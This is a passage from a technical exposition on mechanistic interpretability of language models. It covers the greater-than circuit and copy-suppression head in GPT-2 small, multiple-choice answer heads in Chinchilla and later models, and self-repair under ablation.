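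In the corrupted prompts, the last two digits of the start year are 01, as in "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". On these prompts, a component that favours years after the start year will favour everything from 02 upwards, including years that are wrong for the clean prompt.

### Carrying the year and favouring later ones

The researchers used path patching to work backwards from the logits. The direct routes to the output with the largest effects came from MLP layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1. MLP layers can't retrieve the start year on their own, so the researchers then patched the routes into each layer to find which heads supply the year. Layers 10 and 11 depend mostly on the MLP layers before them, layer 9 also depends on head 9.1, and layer 8 depends on six heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11).

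The researchers multiplied the outputs of the heads and MLP layers by the unembedding matrix to find out what they contribute. The heads attend from the final position to the start year's last two digits and raise the logit of those digits most. By themselves, they would push the model towards repeating "32", which is a wrong answer. MLP layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of years above the start year. MLP layer 11 raises the logits of roughly the next fifty years, which may reflect how long wars and reigns tend to last.

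Layer 8 does not favour later years in this way. Separate patches show that it works mainly by supplying the later layers:

| MLP layer | Drop in performance from patching its direct route to the logits | Drop from patching its routes through later MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

Layer 11 is the last layer, so it can only act directly.

### Keeping the circuit and corrupting it

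Hanna and colleagues tested whether these seven heads and four MLP layers are sufficient by running the model with corrupted values everywhere except along the circuit's routes. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they give as 89.5% of the full model's score (dividing by the full model's 81.7% gives 89.0%). The heads still received entirely clean input, so the test didn't check how they obtain the start year. A longer circuit that also includes early components at the start year's position scored 71.5%.

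The test of necessity did the reverse, putting corrupted values in the circuit and clean ones elsewhere. The probability difference fell to −36.6%, so the model favoured wrong years. This figure overstates the effect of losing the circuit's information, because the corrupted values also supply a false start year, 01, which promotes early years that are usually wrong. A model that ignored the start year and spread its probability evenly over 00 to 99 would average about −2%.

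Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, also found that with such corrupted prompts, corrupting the circuit alone did more damage than corrupting the whole model. The effect disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros instead, and they concluded that this kind of test is not enough to judge a circuit.

Other tests by Shi and colleagues suggest that the circuit is real but its boundaries are imprecise. It was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But they could remove about half of its edges without making it less faithful, and when they corrupted the circuit, the rest of the model still had some information about the task.

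How good the circuit looks for its size also depends on the ablation method. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) reports that, under the usual ablation methods, a search could find smaller circuits with 70–84% less error than this one. When the ablation instead replaced activations with constants chosen to harm the model's performance least, the best circuit of the same size had only 42% less error.

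### Why no single neuron makes the comparison

An MLP neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the logits, multiplied by how active the neuron is. Neuron $n$ therefore contributes

$$a_n(\text{YY}) \times w_n(y)$$

to the logit of the answer $y$. The start year affects only the activation $a_n$. It can make the neuron's preferences stronger or weaker, but it can't move the point at which they change from earlier to later years. The right answers do require that point to move, from 32 to 33 when the start year changes from 1732 to 1733. One neuron can't do this, but several together can.

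Suppose three neurons have thresholds of 20, 40 and 60. Each is active only if the start year is at least its threshold, and it then adds 1 to the logits of all years above that threshold. For a start year of 45, the first two neurons are active, so years above 40 gain 2, years from 21 to 40 gain 1, and earlier years gain nothing. For 65, all three are active, and years above 60 gain the most, 3. The cutoff for the largest gain roughly follows the start year in steps of 20, and more neurons would make the steps smaller.

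Hanna and colleagues patched each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP layer 10 and found that most had almost no effect. The important ones followed less regular patterns than in this example. One had no effect for start years between about 10 and 50, and another favoured later years whatever the start year. The summed outputs of the top ten neurons roughly reproduced the comparison, and using the top 100 or 200 made it sharper.

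Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, found a simpler description of the same layer by replacing it with a transcoder, a wider network trained to imitate an MLP layer with only a few units active at a time. A handful of these units recovered most of the model's performance, while the original layer needed many more neurons to do as well. The most important units respond to start years in a certain range and raise the scores of the years that follow, much like the three neurons above. But a transcoder only approximates the layer, and including the 24th unit made performance drop sharply.

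Dunefsky and colleagues also confirmed that head 9.1 supplies layer 10 with the start year. Part of their evidence came from the weights alone. They calculated how strongly each of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary could activate the important units through head 9.1, and two-digit numbers were among the strongest. They had chosen the units using prompts about a war in the 1700s, but the connection is in the weights, so it exists on any prompt.

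Larger models can compare numbers differently. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad et al., 2026) studies Qwen2.5-7B on prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is" and identifies 12 important neurons in two consecutive MLP layers. Neurons in the earlier layer compare numbers within limited ranges, and some in the later layer respond positively whenever the second number is larger, over the whole range tested. A single neuron can do this because the model only has to decide between two positions, whereas the year task requires ranking about a hundred possible answers.

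### New prompts that call for a larger number

Hanna and colleagues then tested whether GPT-2 small uses the circuit on other prompts. It favoured larger numbers on all three of the following, with probability differences of at least 69%. The last column gives the share of performance that remained when they ablated every edge outside the original circuit:

| Prompt | Performance kept |
|---|---|
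| "The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | 98.8% |
| "The price of that [luxury good] ranges from 17YY to 17" (with a dollar sign before each number) | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | 67.8% |

The circuit works about as well on the two reworded sentences as on the original template. An appendix to the study gives both figures as above 90%, so the one for prices may be a few points too low. The price prompts are more informative because they do not involve dates. On the number sequence, the model used the whole circuit plus MLP layer 7 and two more heads, 6.1 and 7.11. Adding these raised the figure to 90.3%. But the researchers chose the additions by examining the same kind of sequence, so this result does not test whether the larger circuit would work on anything else.

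Another method has since confirmed the link between years and prices. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared twelve tasks in GPT-2 small without using corrupted prompts to find the important components. They looked for gradient patterns that stayed the same across paraphrases of each task, and found that the year and price tasks were closely related. Two heads, 9.1 and 10.7, seemed to be specific to these two tasks. Keeping only the part of the residual stream associated with these heads raised scores by 0.32 on years and 0.40 on prices, but did not raise them on any of the other ten tasks.

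Head 10.7 is not in the 2023 circuit, but it is one of the Negative Name Movers in the circuit for the Mary and John task. The same intervention lowered the score on that task by 0.50. So "specific" here means that the heads help with only these two tasks, though they can still be active in others.

### Prompts on which the model uses other parts

On three more prompts, GPT-2 small relied on a different set of heads and MLP layers entirely, and it failed on all of them:

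- After "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16", where the numbers are falling, it spread its probability about evenly above and below YY.
- After "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17", where the answer is 05, it often added one to the last number instead of two.
- After "17YY is smaller than 17", it always repeated YY.

The last failure is the most informative because the prompt states the comparison outright. The model has components that could produce a correct answer, but it doesn't use them when the prompt is worded this way.

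### Prompts that call for a smaller number

The opposite error also occurs. After "The [noun] ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small favours larger numbers, although the right answer is smaller. It makes the same mistake after "The [noun] lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7", where the right answer is smaller because years BC count down. In both cases the original circuit alone recovers more than 90% of the model's performance. Corrupting parts of the circuit improves the answers, because those parts push the model towards larger numbers.

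The circuit is active even when the prompt gives no reason to prefer a larger or smaller number. Given a short list of years from one century in random order, the model mostly continues with a number above the last one. The share of smaller numbers grows as the list gets longer, and reaches half at 20 items. Hanna and colleagues found that the same circuit produces this behaviour.

They left open why the circuit becomes active on the wrong prompts, and their choice of corrupted prompts may be one reason their experiments could not answer this. "From the year 1732 to the year 17" and "from the year 1701 to the year 17" both call for a later year, so patching may miss any component that only recognises that a later year is needed. The circuit therefore explains how the model favours larger numbers once this process has been triggered, but not what triggers it. Comparing "started … and ended"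 with "ended … and started" wouldn't help, since the model treats them alike. A rising and a falling list of years would be a more promising pair, because the model behaves differently on them.

### What the name "greater-than" gets wrong

"Greater-than" is too broad a description of when the model uses the circuit, because the model does not use it for "17YY is smaller than 17", where it is needed. The description is also too narrow, because the model uses the circuit for "ended … and started", where the task is to find a smaller number. A faithfulness score would not reveal this second problem, because it measures how closely the circuit matches the model, not the right answer, and so is high when both make the same mistake.

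The new prompts also all used one format, in which the model was given a three- or four-digit number and had to complete a second, partly written number. Hanna and colleagues chose this format deliberately and described the tests as mainly qualitative. It is unknown whether the circuit would play any part in answering a question such as "Is 45 more than 32?"

The circuit's use on several kinds of prompt also does not show that GPT-2 small has a general concept of order. The heads could be passing the start year to MLP layers that have memorised which numbers come after it. The model's internal representations of the start years are arranged in order, which is some evidence of more than memorisation. But when the researchers removed all the information about the year that a linear probe could read from the heads' outputs, the probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%. They concluded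 that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability.

In larger models, the operation a prompt asks for may be a better guide to which circuit is active. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) examined five models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. The circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" were similar whether the expression was in numerals or in words, but the models used different circuits when told to spell it out instead. The study did not include the kind of prompt that GPT-2 small got wrong, in which familiar wording surrounds a request for the opposite answer.

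## Multiple-choice answers in a 70-billion-parameter model

The circuits for names and years both come from GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried similar methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 heads in 80 layers. They wanted to find out whether the methods still work at that size, and to describe what information the heads use, precisely enough to predict how the heads behave on other kinds of prompts.

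### Knowing the answer and naming its letter

The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high school biology to professional accounting. Each prompt gives a question and four options labelled (A) to (D), then ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter. The model has to work out which option is right and then find its letter. Lieberum and colleagues studied only the second step.

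Smaller versions of Chinchilla can't do this step. The table compares accuracy when the model must give the letter with accuracy when the researchers score the text of each option instead:

| Parameters | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would score 25%, so the 7-billion-parameter model encodes some answers that it cannot turn into a letter. In another test, which required no knowledge, the models had to pick which of four options matched a given word fragment. Only the largest model beat chance, while the smaller ones spread their probability evenly over the four letters.

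Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the smaller models fail because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the step is hard. Later results support this. Mueller and colleagues report that the half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored perfectly on questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" In *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues found that Olmo, an open 7-billion-parameter model, went from near chance to near 100% on similar questions between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps.

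### Forty-five components near the output

Lieberum and colleagues looked for the circuit using six MMLU topics, which they do not name. They chose topics on which Chinchilla does particularly well because they assumed the circuit would be easier to find there.

They calculated each component's direct effect from its contribution to the logits, which avoids a separate run for every component. If $\ell_A$ to $\ell_D$ are a component's contributions to the four letters, its net effect on the right letter is

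$$\ell_{\text{right}} - \tfrac{1}{4}(\ell_A+\ell_B+\ell_C+\ell_D).$$

A component that adds 4 to A and nothing to the other letters has a net effect of 3 when A is the correct answer. Like the logit difference, this measure leaves out components that raise all the candidate answers equally. The researchers found several such components, which detect only that the answer should be a letter.

Averaged over 128 prompts, 32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. Patching the outputs of these 45 components from one question into a run on another recovered most of the model's accuracy on the first question's answers. The methods could therefore find a small set of important components among more than 5,000.

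### Why direct and total effects disagreed

Patching the 45 components one at a time gave less clear results. The two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, while head 24.18 had a small direct effect and a very large total effect.

Head 24.18 supplied information to other heads, which accounts for its large total effect. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for the other two components. Later parts of the model may weaken logits that are too strong, or self-repair may occur. Patching could also distort the results because it mixes activations from two prompts, and the direct-effect calculation could distort them because it holds the final normalisation factor fixed.

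When B was the right answer, almost all 45 components had a negative total effect, which the researchers could not explain either. Effects also varied so widely between prompts that a component with a median effect of zero could still have a large effect on some of them. The researchers therefore did not use total effects to narrow down the list. Patching all 45 together shows that the set works as a whole, but some components may not belong in it, because later components may cancel their direct effects.

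### From the right option to its letter

Lieberum and colleagues sorted the heads into four rough groups by where they attend from the final position:

- Correct letter heads attend to the letter of the right option.
- Uniform heads attend about equally to all four letters.
- Single letter heads mostly attend to one particular letter, whatever the answer is.
- Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens and may strengthen information that is already there.

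Most of the 13 MLP layers also contribute strongly to only one or two of the letters. Chinchilla's general ability to answer these questions therefore depends partly on components that could not do the task alone.

The correct letter heads include 40.62, which has the largest direct effect of any head. In the prompt, each letter comes before the text of its option, so the model cannot yet have processed that text at the letter's position. The heads must therefore learn which option is right mainly through their queries at the final position. (A letter's position can hold information about earlier options, and head 30.45 may make use of this.)

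Lieberum and colleagues used path patching into those queries to find heads 19.51, 24.18 and 26.20, which attend to the last tokens of the right option's text. They called these heads content gatherers. The content gatherers bring information about the right option to the final position, where the correct letter heads use it to find the matching letter and raise its logit. This part of the analysis was preliminary and did not establish how the content gatherers recognise the right option.

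### Compressing the heads to three dimensions

Lieberum and colleagues split the correct letter heads' queries and keys into an average over many prompts and a deviation from it, $q=\bar q+d_q$ and $k=\bar k+d_k$. The product that determines a head's attention is then

$$q\cdot k=\bar q\cdot\bar k+d_q\cdot\bar k+\bar q\cdot d_k+d_q\cdot d_k .$$

The first two terms are the same for all four letters. The third could favour one letter over another, but in practice only the last term carried information about which letter was right.

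The researchers then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to data from 1,024 prompts. They kept three directions for the keys and queries of each head and three for its values. These captured roughly 65–80% of the variance in keys and queries and 80–90% of the variance in values. On normal questions, the heads' direct effects stayed about the same, and patching in attention computed from the compressed keys and queries worked as well as using the full ones.

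In head 40.62, the keys formed four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, one for each letter. The queries pointed towards the correct letter's cluster, though less neatly.

Fitting the keys in three dimensions reveals little about what the clusters represent. Keys that differ only by letter amount to four points, and any four points fit in three dimensions once their average is subtracted. One cluster could represent "first item in a list" or "the letter A", because on normal questions the first item is always labelled A.

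### Changing the labels

To find out which it was, Lieberum and colleagues changed the prompts and tested the compressed keys and queries again. They measured the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, and how much of it the patched attention recovered:

| Change to the prompt | Result with the compressed keys and queries |
|---|---|
| Periods or semicolons between the options instead of line breaks | No significant difference |
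| No introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | Recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| Labels 1, 2, 3, 4 | The heads seemed to contribute nothing, and Chinchilla itself did poorly |

The three dimensions were still partly useful when the options were labelled with random letters such as O, E, B and P, so "Nth item in a list" is only a partial explanation of what they encode. They would have worked just as well as before if they encoded only an option's place in the list, and not at all if they encoded only the identity of A, B, C and D. The numbers are harder to interpret because the model could not do the task well and the researchers also had to change other parts of the prompt.

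With random letters, the deviations in the keys and queries still pointed in roughly the usual directions but were shorter. In an invented example, if the right letter's score is 4 higher than each of the others, the softmax gives it 95% of the attention among the four letters. If the deviations in the query and the keys both shrink by half, the gap falls to 1 and the share to 48%. A head can therefore represent list position in the same direction as before and still often fail to pick out the right label.

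The three dimensions might combine a list feature with a separate feature for letter identity. Or there might be a single list feature that is weaker for unfamiliar lists, because few texts label their items X, P, B and G. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Lieberum and colleagues also wrote the head's operation as a short program that finds each label's item number, compares it with the correct item's number, and copies the matching label. They warned that this is accurate only to a first approximation. A reader could not use the program to predict how the head behaves on a list labelled 1, 2, C, D.

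### Finding a part and knowing what it represents

Lieberum and colleagues found largely the same important components on the questions about word fragments as on MMLU, but the description of what those components represent generalized less well. "Correct letter head" describes well where these heads attend when the labels are A to D. To learn what information the heads use to choose a label, researchers need prompts on which the possible explanations make different predictions.

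*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more extreme example of locating a part without explaining what it does. Removing head 0.14 from Llama-3.2-3B lowered its MMLU accuracy from 60.4% to 23.7%, slightly below chance, but lowered its score on a set of maths problems by only 1.3 points. Removing head 0.16 instead lowered the MMLU score almost as much. These heads are clearly necessary for the benchmark, but the scores don't show why. The heads might help the model recognise the format, mark the labels, or supply something else that later layers need.

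### Position and letter in later models

Chinchilla is not public, so later researchers have looked for similar mechanisms in open models. Wiegreffe and colleagues patched the residual stream at the final position of Olmo, one layer at a time. With the labels A to D, layer 24 was decisive. When they patched from prompts labelled Q, Z, R and X, the new letter was clearly the most likely answer only from layer 29. Before layer 29, Olmo gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. A small Qwen model also switched late. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the right option and layer 29 the label at that position.

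Mueller and colleagues tested position and label separately in 2025. Suppose one prompt has the labels A to D, and a second has Q, Z, R and X, with its third option correct. If a patch from the second prompt into the first transfers the position, the model should answer C, but if it transfers the label, the model should answer R. Using school science questions, the researchers trained DAS to find directions in the residual stream for position and for label. In the best layer, patching the position direction gave the expected answer in 88% of cases in Gemma 2 and 84% in Llama 3.1. Patching the label direction did so in 94% of cases in Gemma 2 and 99% in Llama 3.1. Both models therefore have a representation of position that researchers can change separately from the label, although these results don't show which heads use it.

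The right option's position seems to be available before its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, then shuffled the labels without retraining the probes. At the line break after the last option, the probes could still identify the position of the right option but not its new letter. Just before the answer, they could identify the letter but not the position. Shuffling the labels substantially rearranged Qwen's representations of them, while Llama's depended more on the order of the list. Chinchilla's mixture of list position and letter identity may therefore be typical of only some models.

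However, patching the probes' directions at that last line break had almost no effect on the answer, so the model may not use the information there in that form. A signal at the end of each option had more influence. Wong and colleagues found a direction that indicates whether an option is correct and patched it between options with the same letter in two prompts. This closed 75–87% of the gap in the right answer's logit in Llama and 38–45% in Qwen. Patching between options with the same text closed at most 5%. They took this as evidence that the signal is tied to the letter. But an option with the same text is correct in both prompts, so patching would change little along this direction.

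### What marks the right option

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses an option when asked in what year World War II ended. They found heads that attend to an option when its tokens carry features for "correct answer". Suppressing these features on the right option and adding them to a wrong one changed the model's answer. This mechanism could fill the gap in the account of Chinchilla's content gatherers, though the study covers only one question in a different model.

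The forum post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that such features can't be the whole mechanism. If the question comes after the options, the model processes the options without the information needed to identify the right one. Yet Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 91.8% on school science questions in this order, compared with 98.6% in the usual one. Nearly the same heads had the largest direct effects in both orders, and the same was true of two smaller Llama models on simpler questions. But direct effects mainly reveal the last steps before the output. As the post acknowledges, two different ways of recognising the right option could lead to the same final heads.

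*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how misleading text changes a model's answer, gives a more detailed account of these heads. It identifies a few influential heads in each of four open models. These heads attend to the end of an option's text and copy that option's identity, so they resemble Chinchilla's content gatherers more than its correct letter heads. In Llama 3, restoring only the attention pattern of head 17.24 raised the probability of the right answer by 42.1 points, compared with 47.3 for restoring its whole output. Which option the head selects depends largely on how far each option's representation extends along a single direction, and changing that value steers the model towards a chosen option.

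Sun and colleagues then tested the heads on questions where added context gives a good reason to change the answer from "cannot be determined" to a definite one. Head 17.24 again had the largest effect of Llama's 1,024 heads, and patching it alone produced the new answer in 44.6% of cases. Patching the top head in Qwen 3 did so in only 6.0%. The head is therefore not specific to persuasion, at least in Llama, although the first set of prompts alone might have suggested that it was. Both sets of prompts labelled their options with the first letters of the alphabet, so they do not test whether the head would work as well with O, E, B and P.

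## One attention head on ordinary text

The studies above start from a task and look for the parts of a model that carry it out. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) started from a single part, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, and studied what it does across ordinary web text. Wang and colleagues had labelled it a Negative Name Mover because it lowers the logit of "Mary", the right answer, on the sentences about Mary and John. Training is unlikely to produce a head whose main effect is to make answers worse, so the effect on those sentences was probably a by-product of a more useful function.

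### Copy suppression in three steps

McDougall and colleagues found that the head mainly stops the model from repeating words that are already in the text. They call this copy suppression. Their example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

1. Components in earlier layers predict "love", a word that has already occurred.
2. At "and", head 10.7 attends back to "love", because the model is currently predicting that word.
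3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more probable.

The same steps explain the head's behavior on the Mary and John sentences. The Name Movers predict "Mary", a word from earlier in the sentence, so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. The right answer in those templates is always a copy of an earlier word, so suppressing copies makes the prediction worse. The head also suppresses copies when a sequence of random tokens is repeated exactly, where copying is again correct. It ranked highest for suppression among all the model's heads on both tests.

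### Evidence from web text

To test this account, the researchers used OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. They replaced the head's output with its average and measured how much worse the model became at predicting each next token. The 5% of tokens where the head helped most accounted for half of its total benefit. They sampled from these tokens and counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

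- Just before the head acts, the model's ten most likely next tokens include one that is already in the text.
- That token is one of the two to which the head attends most.
- It is also one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most.

For the first condition, they used the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at that point by the unembedding matrix, as if the model ended there.

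Of the sampled cases, 80% met all three conditions. In one, a text about Adobe users with easily guessed passwords had already mentioned "Adobe", and the head lowered the chance of a second "Adobe" where the next word was "passwords". The sample does not cover the other half of the head's benefit. It also leaves out the tokens on which the head makes predictions worse, which are almost as common as those on which it helps.

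### Reading the mechanism from the weights

McDougall and colleagues also tested the second and third steps without running the model on any text. Let $m(t)$ be the output of the first MLP layer for token $t$ alone, with no information from other tokens. They used this to represent the token because later heads in GPT-2 small often rely on it more than on the original embedding. If head 10.7 attends only to $t$, and layer normalisation is left aside, it changes the logits by

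$$W_U W_O W_V\, m(t).$$

This is a list of about 50,000 changes, one for each token in the vocabulary. If the head suppresses copies, the entry for $t$ itself should be among the most negative. For 84.7% of tokens, it was one of the ten lowest.

In the second step, they calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting a particular token $p$. They made a query from the unembedding vector of $p$ and compared it with keys made from $m(t)$ for every $t$. For 95.7% of tokens, the best match for $p$ was $p$ itself. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a head that only matched identical tokens might also have produced this result. But when the researchers made the queries from $m(p)$, as if $p$ were the current token rather than the predicted one, the match was much weaker.

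Such calculations depend less on the choice of prompts than patching does, because the weights are the same for every input and the calculation covers the whole vocabulary. If head 10.7 tends to lower the logit for "love" when it attends to "love", it has that tendency in novels as well as in templates.

However, the head never receives the input this calculation assumes, because by layer 10 the residual stream at "love" also contains what earlier layers have added about the surrounding words. McDougall and colleagues tested how much this matters on text where the head was most useful. When they reduced the keys to the part that matches $m(t)$, attention to the relevant tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. Reducing the queries to the direction of the predicted token also lowered attention in many cases, so the idealised matching explains only part of the head's attention.

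The percentages also give every token equal weight, however often it occurs. The tokens that the head suppresses least include "of", "the" and "to", which are among the most common words in English. But the result was similar on real text. In 78.2% of the cases where the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, applied this approach to every head in six models. They made lists of word pairs, such as countries and their capitals, and checked from $W_V$ and $W_O$ whether each head would promote the second word after attending to the first. In some cases, the results predicted real behaviour. When they removed the heads identified for capitals from the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, its accuracy at naming capitals fell from 97% to 0%.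 When they removed random heads instead, accuracy was 95%.

Their results also show that reading the weights can mislead. In GPT-2 XL, the scores for copying names correlated with the heads' outputs at 0.97 when each head could attend only to the name, but at 0.70 when the heads could also attend to the rest of the prompt. Like Wang and colleagues' copy scores, the method does not show when a head attends to a word. It also covers only relations between single tokens, so it would not identify the role of a head that passes on the position of a name, as some heads in the circuit for Mary and John do.

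In GPT-2 small, Elhelo and Geva found 25 heads outside the published circuit that copy or suppress names. They also found additional functions in every head that earlier studies had described. Their threshold was low, since a head had to work for only 15% of the pairs on a list, but a head's role in one circuit is still probably not its only one. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which examines the ten most prominent features of each head in GPT-2 small, similarly cautions that a head with several roles can appear to have only one if that role stands out.

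### What the 76.9% measures

To estimate how much of head 10.7's behaviour is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. Its output at each position is a sum of vectors, one from each token it can attend to, weighted by attention. They restricted this sum in two ways:

1. They kept only the vectors from the 5% of those tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages.
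2. From each remaining vector, they kept only the part along that token's own unembedding direction, and only if it lowered the token's logit.

After "All's fair in love and", the head can still lower "love" but can do almost nothing else. The researchers then compared the model's predictions with those of the unmodified model, using the KL divergence. The share of the effect preserved is

$$1-\frac{\bar D_{\text{restricted}}}{\bar D_{\text{removed}}},$$

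where $\bar D_{\text{restricted}}$ is the average divergence with the restricted head and $\bar D_{\text{removed}}$ is the average when the head's whole direct contribution is replaced with its mean. If these were 0.023 and 0.100, for example, the share would be 77%. The measured share was 76.9%, rising to 88.1% on the 1% of tokens where removing the head changed the predictions most.

Variants of the test gave very different figures:

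| Test | Share preserved |
|---|---|
| Both restrictions | 76.9% |
| Only the restriction on which tokens count | 95.2% |
| Only the restriction on what the head writes | 81.1% |
| Both, measured by average change in loss | 82% |
| Both, measured by average absolute change in loss | 45% |
| Attention recalculated from the predicted tokens alone, output unrestricted | 25% |
| The same, with related words included and adjustments fitted for each token | 61% |

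When the researchers averaged changes in loss, tokens on which the restricted head did too well offset those on which it did too badly. These errors cannot cancel out in the absolute measure, which helps explain the drop from 82% to 45%. KL divergence also gives little weight to changes in a token that was already very unlikely, even if that token came next.

The last two rows address a more basic omission in the main test, which uses the head's real attention weights for the tokens it keeps and so does not explain how strongly the head attends to each one. When the researchers recalculated attention using only how strongly the model was predicting each earlier token, they recovered 25% of the effect. Many failures involved names and closely related words. For example, the head may suppress "prison" after "prisons", or one form of a verb after another. Allowing for such words and fitting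 two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary raised the figure to 61%, but the fitted numbers do not explain why some tokens get more attention than others.

The 76.9% also covers only the head's direct effect on the logits, but this leaves out little because most of the head's effect on loss is direct. A greater concern is that many other heads in the last three layers scored above 50% on the same kind of test, although head 10.7 scored highest. A high score is therefore only moderately specific to copy suppression. The 80% of sampled cases and the weights are better evidence that this head mainly does copy suppression.

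### How suppression causes self-repair

The Name Movers add to the logit of "Mary", and head 10.7 subtracts from it in response. Ablating the Name Movers makes the model predict "Mary" less strongly, so head 10.7 subtracts less, which restores part of the lost logit difference.

McDougall and colleagues measured this by comparing every later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after the ablation. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the total recovery. Ahmad and colleagues later found the same kind of response when they gradually weakened the Name Movers.

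Backup heads make up for the loss in the opposite way. They copy the names they attend to, but attend less to a name when the Name Movers are already promoting it. After the ablation, they attend more to "Mary" and copy it. The researchers could not fully explain what triggers this change. For most backup heads, removing the direction that represents "Mary" from the signal made little difference.

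Rushing and Nanda (2024) report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that the backup heads also copy names on more general text when nothing has been ablated. The label "backup" therefore describes what these heads do on the templates, where the Name Movers usually act first.

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on ordinary text in several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text and calculated

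$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect},$$

where both changes refer to the logit of the correct next token. If a head had been adding 0.5 to that logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens the repair exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head.

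Part of the repair came from individual neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components write. Another part came from layer normalisation, which has no trained response to a missing head. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a scaling factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more. For a head whose output reaches only the final residual stream,

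$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, which understates the head's contribution by more than half. A logit difference is less sensitive to this problem. If the difference is 3 and the head contributed 0.5 of it, the change at the same $S/S'$ is −0.45. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but they regard this figure as a rough indication.

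### What this does to importance scores

Self-repair makes an ablation score hard to interpret. Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit difference and a later head B subtracts 1 in response. Ablating A removes both effects, so the logit difference falls by only 1. This score correctly measures what the model loses without A, but it is half of what A contributes when the model runs normally.

A search that keeps only components that help with the task will also miss head B. Ablating B may not reveal its full effect if another head suppresses the same token. In GPT-2 small, head 11.10 often suppresses more when head 10.7 is ablated.

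Rushing and Nanda think that most circuit searches can tolerate partial repair. A search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair seldom changes how a component is classified. Misclassification is more likely for components near the cutoff and on narrow sets of prompts, where repair may happen to be complete. To reduce the problem, Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation factor fixed, or using path patching.

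*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in newer models even without ablation, based on comparing what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the model tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The correction grew or shrank with the strength of the previous layer's output. Ablating a layer in such a model would therefore also remove some of the correction, so the total effect would understate what the layer wrote. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so studies of self-repair in GPT-2 may miss a common cause of it in later models.

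### Heads that two tasks share

Head 10.7 does the same thing on web text and on the sentences about Mary and John. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether larger parts of a circuit also carry over from one task to another. They used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small did poorly on their second task. In that task, the prompt gives one solved example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one.

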